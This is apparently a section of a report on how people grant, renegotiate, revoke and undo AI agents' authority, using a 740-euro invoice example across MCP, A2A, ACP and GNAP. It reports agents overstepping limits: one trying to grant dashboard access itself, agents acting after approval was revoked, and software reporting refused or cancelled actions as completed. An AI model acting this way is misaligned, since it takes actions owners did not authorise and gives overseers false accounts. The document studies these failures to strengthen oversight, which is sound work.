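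An old permission can also outlast the situation in which the user gave it. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes an agent about to delete a company's live database under a permission the user granted three hours earlier. The permission is still valid, so under MCP the deletion goes ahead, and the service has no standard way to require a fresh confirmation first. WorkOS has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, but the specification supports its reading. MCP's "step-up" flow adds permissions, whereas OAuth's extension of nearly the same name checks for a recent login, so a designer who wants both has to combine them.

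Under MCP, the agent's software should also repeat a request only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent. This is a sensible guard against endless loops, but it relies on the software to count its own attempts.

A2A passes a request for authority up a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide, so an owner can receive a request from an agent she didn't delegate to herself. AGNTCY notes that the specification deliberately leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. Developers have started filling this gap with their own conventions. Docs.rs' *a2a-rust 0.1.0*, a software kit for building A2A agents, has a format with fields for the requested permissions and a readable explanation. Agents built with different kits may not share such a convention.

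Counter-offers are the weakest point overall, though two of the protocols have a feature that could help. In MCP's July revision, a service can return an interim result that asks the user for information, and Model Context Protocol (2026) has the agent's software send the answer back when it retries the original request. ACP has adopted a similar feature, and Agent Client Protocol requires that users can edit the values in such a form before sending it. The agent could therefore offer the owner a form with 740 filled in, and she could change it to 600. But neither feature turns that number into a limit at the bank.

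### The 740-euro payment in GNAP

GNAP comes closest to a negotiation, so it is the fairest protocol to test. Suppose the bank runs both the server that issues tokens and the service that makes payments. *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP)*, by Richer and Imbault, sets out the messages, which would run roughly as follows.

1. **The existing grant.** On day 1 the bank gave the agent a token for invoices of up to 500 euros, and an address at which to continue the negotiation. GNAP has standard fields for such things as the actions that a token permits. It has none for a spending limit, so the bank has added its own.

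2. **The proposal.** On day 3 the agent sends a `PATCH` request to that address, asking to make one payment of 740 euros to a named supplier. It includes a way for the bank to bring the owner into the exchange. *There is no standard place for the late fee, the deadline or the cheapest alternative.*

3. **The wait.** The bank marks the request as pending and tells the agent how many seconds to wait before checking again. The agent's first token still works, so it can go on paying smaller invoices. If the bank can't reach the owner, it still tells the agent that the attempt is over, and the agent may be able to try other terms. *The agent has no standard way to indicate that an answer after half past six will be useless.*

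4. **The decision.** The owner sees a page that the bank designed. *She can't reply "yes, if the bank details are the same as last month" unless the page happens to offer that condition.*

5. **A refusal.** If she refuses, the agent receives the code `user_denied`. The bank can leave the negotiation open, so that the agent can ask for something smaller. *The code doesn't carry her reason or what she would accept.* The agent might come back with 600 euros when her objection was to the supplier.

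6. **The grant.** If she approves, the bank issues a second token for the 740-euro payment, with its own expiry time. A change to a grant never alters tokens that the agent already holds, so the first token keeps its 500-euro limit.

7. **The payment.** The agent presents the second token and the bank pays. *GNAP has no message for the bookkeeper.*

Extensions could fill most of these gaps, since GNAP allows new fields. A bank and an agent vendor could already agree on a field for the deadline. The owner would benefit only if her bank and vendor agreed on the same field.

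Another problem is that the owner's approval of one payment could become a standing permission. In GNAP, Richer and Imbault allow the server to remember the widest access that the owner has approved, and to issue tokens for parts of it later without asking her again. In their example, a program gets access to one resource, then to two together, and can afterwards obtain a token for either one without a new prompt. This is convenient for a photo album, but for payments GNAP leaves it to the bank to prevent such reuse.

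Vuppala's design for office software avoids the problem by making each confirmation usable only once. The system stores exactly what the user confirmed and accepts one matching request. If the reply gets lost and the agent repeats the request, the system returns the original tracking number and does nothing further. A request that differs in any detail needs a new confirmation. If the bank used the same rule, an agent that lost its connection before the reply arrived couldn't pay the 740 euros twice.

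### When the agent writes the question

ACP has the most detailed rules for what a person sees. According to Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, the agent writes the title of a permission request and the options the user can choose from, and may add a description and a structured account of the action. The agent must offer at least one option, but none has to be a refusal. The draft's example of a request to run a test suite offers only "Allow once". A user could still cancel all of the agent's work, but that is a poor substitute for being able to refuse a single request.

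*v2 Permission Requests*, benbrandt's proposal for this format, includes a prompt that reads "Continue with elevated permissions?" and has no structured details. The example shows the smallest message the format allows and isn't recommended wording, but a person who approved it would not have agreed to any particular action, amount or end date. Under the draft, the agent also remembers choices marked "always", but the draft doesn't define which later actions count as the same kind or when the permission ends.

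Version 2 of the draft improves the record in one way, by keeping an agent's reasons for asking separate from the description of the action. In version 1, agents tended to put their reasons into the fields that describe the action, which could change how the action appeared elsewhere in the session. To guard against misunderstandings, the draft also forbids an agent from treating an answer it doesn't recognise as approval.

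Session modes, a feature of version 1, matter more for the autonomy level. Agent Client Protocol's *Session Modes* describes modes such as one in which the agent asks before every change and one in which it edits freely. Both the user and the agent can switch modes, and the agent notifies the user's editor when it does so. The agent will usually ask first when it has finished a plan and wants to start work. The sample prompt for this includes the choice "Yes, and auto-accept all actions". With one click, a user approves a plan she has just read and gives up her say over every step that follows, although people give these two decisions different amounts of thought.

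The version 2 draft drops modes and moves such settings into general configuration options. Agent Client Protocol's *ACP v2 is available in Draft* (2026) advises developers to support both versions, so version 1 will remain in use for a while.

A specification also can't ensure that products follow it. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user reported that the coding tool Cursor offered no way to grant an extra permission during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. Another post on Cursor's forum, *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client*, describes an action that the software rejected internally but reported as "completed". These are single reports about particular versions, but the second fault is still worth guarding against because a false entry is worse than a missing one. A bookkeeper who saw a refused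 payment marked as completed would have no reason to pay the bill.

### Mode confusion in aviation

Mode confusion occurs when people misjudge which mode automated equipment is in and act as if it were in another. Researchers have studied it most closely in aircraft. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), explain how it changed as automation improved. With simple equipment, people who mistook the mode mainly made errors by doing something, such as entering a number that the machine interpreted in the wrong units. Later systems could change modes by themselves, in response to the situation or to an earlier input. Pilots then also made errors by doing nothing, because they didn't know there was anything to correct.

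In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had chosen an autopilot mode that made the aircraft begin to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back. This combination put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the speed. He believed it would still maintain the speed he had selected, but the airspeed fell more than 30 knots below the target. The board blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation, its inadequate description in manuals and training, and the crew's non-standard communication about it.

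The word HOLD was on the pilots' display, but displaying a change doesn't ensure that anyone notices or understands it. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced pilots flying a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the display of active modes. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had come on, and missed changes the automation made. Sometimes they looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the flight.

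The owner usually has hours to react, where pilots may have seconds. But those pilots were trained professionals who had little to do except watch their instruments, while she looks at her agent's settings perhaps once a week. If she allowed automatic payment for one busy afternoon and the setting stayed on, she might believe for days that the agent was still asking her before it paid. She would receive no requests, which is also what she would see if the agent still had to ask but had no payments to make.

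### Read-back and a visible current state

Pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio so that the controller can catch a misheard altitude. An agent could likewise repeat each change to its owner. For the invoice, it might reply: "I may pay invoice 218, for 740 euros, until 18:30 today. The limit for every other invoice is still 500 euros." If the owner had meant to raise the limit generally, or the agent had understood it that way, the owner could correct the mistake before any money moved.

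This tests only whether the agent understood. The bank may have recorded something else, for instance if a badly designed page led the owner to set 740 as the new limit for all invoices. The agent could then repeat her instruction accurately and still be wrong about what it can do. Because the bank controls the money, it should also send her the terms it will enforce, taken from its own records. Comparing the two messages would let her catch an error that neither would reveal alone.

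Vuppala makes a similar distinction between an approved permission and one that works. In his example, a manager approves an employee's access to a dashboard, but a missing licence could still keep her out. The agent has to check whether her own account can open it before telling her she has access. If it can't check, it reports that the access is unverified. For the 740 euros, the agent should confirm that the bank has accepted the new terms before it promises the supplier anything.

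Because read-back happens only once and people forget, the owner also needs somewhere to see the current terms, including who last changed them and when each exception ends. The eye-tracking results suggest that she won't look there often. It would help to show the same facts where she is already looking, for example by adding "paid under today's exception; normal limit 500 euros" to the payment notification. When an autonomy level has been high for longer than usual, the agent's software could remind her of it without asking her to do anything.

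Notices are useful only up to a point, because they compete with requests for approval for the owner's attention, and the earlier findings on habit probably apply to both. Ignoring a notice is less harmful, though, because it leaves the owner no worse informed than before, whereas approving a request without reading it hands over authority.

### Telling sub-agents and outside services

Other agents may also be working under the owner's terms. Suppose her agent has delegated foreign-currency payments to a second agent and passed on the 500-euro limit. If she lowers the limit to 300 euros and only the first agent is told, the second will keep paying bills of 450 euros.

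Messages also change as agents pass them along. If each agent in a chain passes on a restriction correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the restriction survives four hand-overs only 81% of the time. To explain one way errors spread, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a worker carries out without thinking critically about them. Today's agents have a wide zone because they comply with almost anything that doesn't break a safety rule, so each agent in a chain forwards a slightly wrong instruction as readily as a right one. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when an instruction seems harmless but is ambiguous in context, and then to question it or ask a person. For example, an agent told "the limit is now 740" should ask whether that means one invoice or all of them.

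Questioning every message would be slow. It would be more reliable for every agent in the chain to read the terms from one record that the owner controls, so that no agent depends on another's account of them. Each version of the terms would carry a number, like the counter in Shajari's trading system, and the bank would reject a payment made under an old number. A sub-agent that missed the announcement would then learn of the change when it next tried to pay. Every service involved would have to check the record, which is reasonable to require of a bank but demanding for a supplier's website.

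When the owner reduces the agent's authority, the bank should apply the lower limit first, and everyone else can hear about it afterwards, since the worst result is a failed payment. When the owner expands it, the people who watch the account should hear first, so that the agent can never spend more without anyone knowing. Telling the bookkeeper about the 740 euros ten minutes before the payment has no downside and prevents a false alarm, whereas ten minutes after the payment he may already have called the bank.

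Each party should be told only what it needs to know about a change. The bank needs the agent's exact spending limit, and the bookkeeper needs the limit and the reason. A supplier needs to know only when payment will arrive. If suppliers learned that the agent could pay up to 800 euros without asking anyone, some might start sending bills for just under that amount.

People also need to be told about failures. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software coordinating agents track responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as the progress of the work. When something fails, the software can then involve whoever is affected, whereas a simpler system would just run the model again. If the bank rejected the 740-euro payment at six o'clock, the software would find an open commitment to pay invoice 218 by half past six and alert the bookkeeper while he could still act.

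### What the record should contain

Vuppala's account of testing an office assistant shows what goes wrong without a proper record. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant was supposed to file a request for access, but it tried to grant the access itself without being told to. If an agent like this works through a shared administrator account, the log shows an administrator granting access, and nobody can later tell who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

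His remedy is for the agent to act under its own identity, with a record of the agent, the person it acts for, the resource and the single action permitted. He wants the record to include what the person saw when she confirmed. Refused attempts should go into a log that the agent can't edit. The record is worthless if the agent can press "Approve" itself, so the proof of approval must be something the agent can't produce. When the stakes are high, this could be a fingerprint or a passkey (a login key stored on the person's device).

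For a renegotiation, the record also needs the earlier terms and the people who learned of the change. An entry for the invoice might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Terms before | 500 euros per invoice, 5,000 per week |
| Terms after | One payment of 740 euros for invoice 218, counted towards the weekly 5,000; nothing else changes |
| Proposed by | The payment agent, day 3, 14:10 |
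| Reason given | Late fee of 40 euros if unpaid by 18:30 |
| Decided by | The owner, 15:25, confirmed with her passkey |
| What she saw | The full text of the request, stored unchanged |
| Ends | After one payment, or at 18:30 |
| Confirmed by | The bank, 15:26; the agent, 15:26; the bookkeeper, 15:40 |

The entry separates the reason the agent gave from the facts the owner confirmed. If the supplier turns out to have waived the late fee, the owner can see that she relied on wrong information and who supplied it. But a full history of requests also reveals a good deal about a company's cash and suppliers, so the owner should decide who can read it and how long the bank or vendor keeps it.

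### The design requirement and a study of notice

A protocol should keep the terms in one record outside the agent, and the software that enforces them should use that record. Every proposal should include a reason, as well as the limit and end date that informed approval already requires. Today's protocols make all three optional or omit them. A change should take effect only after the enforcing software has confirmed it and the agent has read it back. Terms that no software can enforce, such as spending cash sparingly, can stay in the conversation, but the owner should treat them as requests and limit what she could lose if the agent forgot them.

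How much each of these measures helps is still unknown, but two experiments would do much to answer the question. In the first, researchers would give agents tasks long enough to trigger compaction and change a limit halfway through. Some agents would have the limit only in the conversation, some in a file of notes that they reread before acting, and some in a permission system. The researchers would count each group's violations and the permitted actions it wrongly avoided.

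The second would test people over several weeks as they used an agent whose authority changed from time to time. Each group would receive either a plain announcement of each change, a read-back, or a read-back plus reminders in later notifications. At random moments the researchers would ask, "What is the most your agent could spend right now without asking you?" and compare the answer with the record. With one question per person, about 120 people in each group would give a good chance of distinguishing 70% correct answers from 85%. The most informative answers would come from participants whose agents had recently stopped asking them.

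## How a change is reversed

Suppose the owner approves the 740-euro payment at 15:25 and changes her mind at 16:00, when she remembers that part of the delivery was faulty. She may want to withdraw the agent's permission to pay, to stop a payment it has begun, or to get back money it has sent. A button marked "Stop" could mean any of these, and each can succeed while the others fail.

| Reversal | What it changes | How it can succeed while the others fail |
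|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing authority | What the agent may do from now on | The bank cancels the agent's access, but a payment it accepted earlier still goes out |
| Stopping work | What the agent is doing now | The agent halts, but its access still works and a scheduled job restarts it the next morning |
| Undoing | What the agent has already done | The supplier refunds the money, and the agent, still running with valid access, sees an unpaid invoice and pays it again |

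The user whose agent was deleting her email had to run to her computer to stop it, and stopping it could not by itself restore the deleted messages.

Even withdrawing authority and stopping the agent together may not be enough to prevent an action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which the software confirms a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. All three confirmations are accurate, but the agent had already placed a message in another system's queue, and a remote worker can still act on it.

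### How long withdrawn authority lasts

Many services check only that an access token is genuine and hasn't expired, which is fast because they don't have to contact the issuer. Such a token keeps working until it expires, even if the owner has withdrawn the authority behind it. If the token expires 60 minutes after the withdrawal and the agent takes 10 actions a minute, the agent can take 600 actions in that time.

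A service can learn of a revocation sooner by regularly downloading a list of revoked tokens, or by asking the issuer whether a token is still valid. OAuth has had a standard for revoking tokens since 2013 and one for checking their validity since 2015. With a check every 30 seconds, the same agent can take at most 5 actions before the service refuses its token. The issuer can also limit how many actions the agent can take before it needs a new token.

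| How the service limits a withdrawn token | Most actions at 10 a minute | Most actions at 100 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only, with 60 minutes left | 600 | 6,000 |
| A new revocation list every 5 minutes | 50 | 500 |
| A check every 30 seconds | 5 | 50 |
| A limit of 20 actions per token | 20 | 20 |
| A check before every action | None, apart from those already accepted | None, apart from those already accepted |

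Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that an agent's speed matters as much as the lifetime of its access token. A minute's delay in revoking a person's access is usually harmless, but a fast agent can do a great deal in that time. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent taking 100 actions per time step took 6,000 unauthorised actions when the token lasted 60 steps, and 50 when each token allowed 50 actions. These results follow directly from the simulation's settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't test it in a real system.

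A limit on the number of actions counts a one-euro payment the same as a 500-euro payment. The owner's weekly limit of 5,000 euros protects her money better, because the agent can't spend more than what is left of it, however many actions its token allows. But the weekly limit doesn't restrict actions that don't spend money, such as emailing suppliers.

Checking more often also makes the agent depend on the system that answers the checks. If that system is down, the service has to either use or reject the last answer it received. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, then refuses high-consequence actions and puts a time limit on any stored answer. This could mean that the owner's agent may still read invoices during an outage but not pay them, and that she sometimes incurs a late fee because of a network fault.

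The timing of the check matters too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested agents whose approval disappeared after they read it but before they acted. When nothing alerted them to the change, all five models usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed it. A timely notice prevented nearly all the unauthorised actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma.

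Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix software and publish the result. In 12 runs with the three models that had responded well to notices, someone revoked permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all 12, while one that checked the permission at the moment of publication published none. In a related set of 12 runs where the agents got no notice, they used a separately authorised test system 11 times after the refusal, so the check did not end all useful work. But the instructions named that alternative, and an agent given no alternative might have stopped.

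Notifying the agent makes sense because it can then change its plan, but the owner's protection should come from the bank checking her current terms when it accepts each payment. Shajari's version counter stops a queued trade after a contraction in the same way.

### Permissions passed to other agents

The owner's agent may have passed some of its authority to other agents. A simple safeguard is to make each derived permission end no later than the one it came from, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes. If the main agent's access ends on day 14, the agent it uses for foreign payments can't keep its access until day 20.

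Withdrawing permission early requires an additional mechanism. Tomašev and colleagues want suspicious behaviour to invalidate tokens along the whole chain of agents at once. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design in which a sub-agent needs regular proof that its parent is still active. Without that proof, the sub-agent's permission lapses after a short period, even if no revocation message reaches it.

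Revoking everything further down the chain can also remove too much. Suppose the owner's agent and the bookkeeper both use the same foreign-payments agent, each under their own authority. If the owner withdraws her agent's delegation, the bookkeeper should still be able to use the foreign-payments agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as links in a network and propose that an agent lose its authority exactly when every path from a principal to that agent runs through the withdrawn link. In this example, the foreign-payments agent keeps its authority because the path through the bookkeeper remains.

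Two simpler methods would make mistakes here. Revoking every agent below the withdrawn link would cut off the bookkeeper. Revoking only the agents visible to the owner's company could miss one that the foreign-payments agent has hired elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested their rule on replayed traces from workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. In all 320 cases where the first method would have removed authority from a shared agent that still had another valid source, their rule preserved it. This shows that the rule works as intended on those workflows, but the test didn't measure how often real companies share agents in this way.

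When several people withdraw at the same time, the software has to remove all the withdrawn links before working out who still has authority. If the owner and the bookkeeper both withdraw at noon and the software handles each withdrawal separately, it could treat the other path as still valid both times and revoke nothing.

A shared agent could also use the bookkeeper's permission to finish payments the owner has revoked. Zhu and Wang therefore require each job to be linked to a specific source of authority. The agent may continue a job under another source only if that source authorises the job by itself and the system records the switch. The bookkeeper's right to pay a supplier in Norway then wouldn't cover a payment that only the owner had authorised.

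### Stopping work that has begun

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used frameworks for building agents. In all six, some kinds of tool could complete an action after the framework had reported it cancelled. An owner could therefore see a payment marked "cancelled" and later find that the money had left her account.

Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, but none of them held back other actions that the agent had started in the same step. Suppose the agent asks to pay the 740 euros and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way. If the owner refuses the payment, the supplier has already been told to expect it. The sixth framework, CrewAI, collects human feedback only after a tool has run.

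When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan had written the tasks to allow this, though, and on a more natural set of customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time. The gap is therefore real, but these figures don't measure how often it causes harm in ordinary use.

Resuming can also repeat actions. LangGraph reruns an interrupted step from the beginning, so an action that came before the approval request can happen twice. Three of the other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of completed work. An agent may also pay twice if it retries a payment that went through after the software reported a timeout. Vuppala's design prevents this by having the bank accept each confirmation only once.

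Protocols often guarantee less than a stop button implies. *Airlock* (2026) notes that under A2A an operator can ask to cancel one task, with no guarantee of success, but has no command to cancel all of them. Some of these limits are reasonable, because a remote service may have passed the point where it can stop. In that case, the software should report that it can't stop the task. Zhu and Wang's protocol reports whether the withdrawn authority can have no further effect, still can, or might, with the last case marked "unknown". It never changes "unknown" to success because of a timeout.

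Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the failures Khan had measured, provided no action could reach the outside world another way. Zhu and Wang found much the same in scripted tests. An already scheduled action still took effect when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority centrally. It failed when the receiving service also blocked that authority. The bank can block payments this way, but the supplier's inbox can't block emails.

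### Undoing what was done

Some actions are *reversible*, meaning that someone can easily restore the earlier state. The owner can delete a draft payment, for example. Others are *compensable*, meaning that a later action can make up for them. If the agent overpays a genuine supplier, a refund returns the money, though the supplier still knows about the mistake and someone has spent time on it. An action is *irreversible* if nothing can restore what mattered, as when an agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor.

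As Safin and Balta point out, which of these applies depends on the action, not on who approved it. A supplier can refund an unauthorised payment as easily as an authorised one. Approval may still affect who bears the loss. European payment law generally requires a bank to refund payments that its customer didn't authorise, but it is less clear whether this covers payments made by an agent using access the customer gave it.

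The same payment also becomes harder to undo as it proceeds:

| State of the 740-euro payment | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| A draft in her own software | Delete it |
| An order to the bank for a later day | Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, usually revoke it until the end of the business day before |
| Sent to the genuine supplier | Ask for a refund or a credit against the next bill |
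| Sent to a fraudster | Ask her bank to try to recall it, with little hope once the fraudster has moved the money |

A customer generally has no right to revoke an order for immediate payment once the bank has received it. An instant transfer in euros reaches the other account within ten seconds. If the agent paid as soon as the owner approved at 15:25 and she changed her mind at 16:00, it would be too late to revoke the payment, and she would depend on the supplier's goodwill for a refund.

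The agent could instead keep the approved payment as a draft until 18:25, five minutes before the deadline, which would give her three hours to delete it. But a technical fault at 18:25 would leave almost no time for a fix, so she might prefer to send the payment at 18:00. Safin and Balta call this approach write staging, in which the agent prepares a change that people can still amend before it becomes final.

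*Sagas* (1987), a database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, divides a long transaction into steps and gives each one a compensating step. If the transaction fails partway through, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Suppose the agent orders parts, pays a deposit and books a courier. To back out, it would cancel the courier, ask for the deposit back and then cancel the order. Cancelling the order first might give the supplier an excuse to keep the deposit.

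Compensation also requires authority. If the owner revokes all her agent's access, it can no longer cancel the courier. She could let it keep a few permissions that can't spend money, such as cancelling bookings and requesting refunds. A hijacked agent could do damage even with these permissions, so if she suspects a hijacking, a person should handle the cancellations and refund requests instead.

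Reversibility can also determine how an agent responds to a failure. Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign a failed task automatically if the task's effects are reversible. If the effects are irreversible and the task is critical, they would have the software stop at once or bring in a person. By this rule, an agent may retry a failed invoice download, but it should ask before repeating a payment that may already have gone through.

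### When outsiders still rely on the agent

Withdrawing an agent's authority may not protect the owner against people who haven't heard of the withdrawal. Suppose a supplier has taken orders from the agent for a year. On day 3 the owner withdraws the agent's right to order and tells only the agent. The next day, a sub-agent whose access still works orders parts for 600 euros, and the supplier delivers them.

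If the agent were a human employee, the owner would probably have to pay. The law distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has given, from *apparent authority*, which exists when the principal's words or actions lead an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, states that ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably hold that belief. German law has a similar rule: if a principal announced a power of attorney to an outsider, it generally continues for that outsider until the principal announces its end, unless the outsider knew or should have known that it had ended.

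These rules apply less directly to software, because the law generally treats it as a tool and the *Restatement* says that it can't be a legal agent. But a court may treat an order placed by the software as the owner's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the airline had to compensate him. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority, but the customer's reasonable reliance mattered in a similar way.

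The UN's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which countries may choose to adopt, deals with the problem more directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. A supplier that had received notice of the withdrawal would therefore have a weak claim to the 600 euros.

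In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse the discretion that people give AI agents. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly for systems that make opaque decisions very quickly. Speed also makes late notice worse, because an agent could place dozens of orders before a letter reached the first supplier.

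The owner should therefore tell everyone who has dealt with the agent when its authority to make commitments ends. Her notice could include a link to a web page or service where suppliers' software can check whether the authority is current. A supplier that agreed to check and didn't would find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority, although courts have not settled how much checking they will expect.

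None of this should affect the 740-euro invoice. If the agent paid it after the withdrawal and the owner owed the money, she has paid a debt earlier than she wanted. It would matter more if the agent had promised the supplier a higher price to keep deliveries going.

### Handing unfinished work back to a person

Stopping an agent often means a person has to finish its work. The largest body of evidence on how quickly people can take over comes from automated driving, where a car may ask its driver to take the wheel.

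*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Across 520 experimental conditions, average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The slowest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they may have used the time they had.

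Within the same studies, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over with a larger time budget, and 1.33 seconds longer when holding a device such as a phone. They were one second faster on their second takeover. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, though that comparison rests on only a few studies. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that a slow response may reflect a lack of motivation to hurry rather than of ability.

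These are averages, but the danger comes from the slowest people. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that individual drivers could take much longer than these averages, and that the meta-analysis measured how soon people took over but not how well.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) combined 51 experiments. Drivers performed worse after doing another task, particularly one with demands similar to those of driving, such as looking at a screen. There was weak evidence that having less time to take over made performance worse. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no detectable effect.

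Under UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that can keep their lane and speed by themselves, the car issues a *transition demand*, a warning that the driver must take over, and keeps driving while it waits for a response. If the driver still hasn't responded after at least 10 seconds, the car begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, slowing down and turning on its hazard lights. It may start this manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. If the car can predict that it will reach its limit, for example at the end of a motorway, it must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before that point.

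Three parts of this arrangement would suit the owner's agent. The agent should keep doing its authorised work while it waits for her. It should ask early enough to leave time for the fallback if she doesn't reply. Someone should choose the fallback beforehand, since the agent may be asking because it can't judge the situation.

The response times from the driving studies don't apply to an agent's owner. A driver is in the seat, can see the road, and is practised at steering. The owner may be on a plane, and when she looks at her phone, she has to work out what the agent has done and why. Her average response time could be hours, and a quick response could easily be a poor one. An audible alert might still help her notice a request, and practice might help her deal with it, but we can't tell from the driving studies by how much.

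The safest fallback also differs. A car that isn't under control has to stop somewhere, even though stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. Most software can pause without harm, but a general rule to stop would be wrong for some jobs, such as the order with one instalment left to pay. A good handback would tell the person what the agent has finished, what is still under way, what she can still undo and when she has to decide.

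### When nobody answers

A protocol needs a default for when a request goes unanswered. Suppose the owner hasn't answered by six o'clock on day 3, and the 740-euro invoice will incur a 40-euro fee after half past six. The agent could *continue* and pay it. It could *pause* this payment and leave the request open. It could *fall back* to a lower autonomy level, at which the bookkeeper decides. Or the request could *expire*, and the agent would have to make a new one before paying.

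The fallback works only if the owner has given the bookkeeper that authority in advance. Suppose she has, and that he answers in time on 60% of occasions, approves every genuine bill and catches 80% of fraudulent ones. If he doesn't answer, the bill stays unpaid. If money sent to a fraudster is lost, the average costs are:

| Default | Cost if 1% of such bills are fraudulent | Cost if 10% are fraudulent |
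|---|---|---|
| Continue | 7 euros | 74 euros |
| Pause | 40 euros | 36 euros |
| Fall back to the bookkeeper | 17 euros | 23 euros |
| Expire | 40 euros | 36 euros |

With these numbers, continuing is cheapest if the chance of fraud is below about 2.4%, leaving the bill unpaid is cheapest if it is above about 21%, and the bookkeeper is the best choice in between. The owner probably doesn't know the chance of fraud that precisely, which is another reason to choose the bookkeeper, since he costs her fairly little whether or not there is fraud.

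Continuing would also need a standing permission from her, since her silence can't authorise the payment.

The owner incurs the same fee on this invoice whether the request is paused or expires. If it is paused, it is still on her phone when she lands at nine. By then she has incurred the fee, and the bookkeeper may have paid the bill from another account, so if she taps "Approve", she is approving a request based on outdated facts. If the request had expired, the agent would have to check the facts and ask again.

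The same applies to an approval she gave in time. If she approves at 18:10 and the bank's system is down until 20:00, the permission should still end at 18:30. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for the broader problem of a permission becoming outdated before its token expires, for instance because the task is finished or the instructions have changed.

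Expiry also protects an owner who has forgotten about the agent, because all the other defaults leave some authority in place until someone acts. But if the whole delegation ends on day 14, every bill after that goes unpaid, so the agent should remind her a few days before. If permissions were very short, she would have to renew them so often that she might stop reading the requests.

The right default also depends on the agent's message. If she doesn't answer a request for more authority, the agent should keep paying the invoices that its existing terms cover. If she doesn't answer a warning that someone may have tampered with the supplier list, it should start no new payments, under the rule that contractions take effect at once. It should stay at the lower level of authority until she restores the higher one, which also keeps it from switching back and forth whenever the warning comes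 and goes.

### The design requirement and two tests

A protocol should offer withdrawal, stopping and undoing as separate commands, and report separately whether each has succeeded, failed or is still uncertain. The service that carries out an action should check the agent's authority at that moment. Every permission should have an end date, and permissions passed to sub-agents should expire no later than the original. The owner should choose a fallback and someone to take over the work before an agent begins anything it might have to hand back. If an action is hard to undo, the agent should delay the final step for as long as the deadline safely allows.

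It is uncertain whether current products can do this, and whether people can take over the work. To test the products, researchers could withdraw authority at random moments while agents worked with sub-agents and outside services, then compare the actions that took effect afterwards with what the software had reported. If no actions took effect after withdrawal in 300 independent trials, the true rate of withdrawals followed by such actions would probably be below 1%.

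To test how well people take tasks back, researchers could have agents return unfinished payments and bookings to them during ordinary working days. They could vary the notice from ten minutes to four hours, and give only half the participants a summary of what was finished and what they could still undo. The main measure should be how many of all the returned jobs, including those nobody picked up, end correctly, because a person can reply quickly and still pay the wrong bill.
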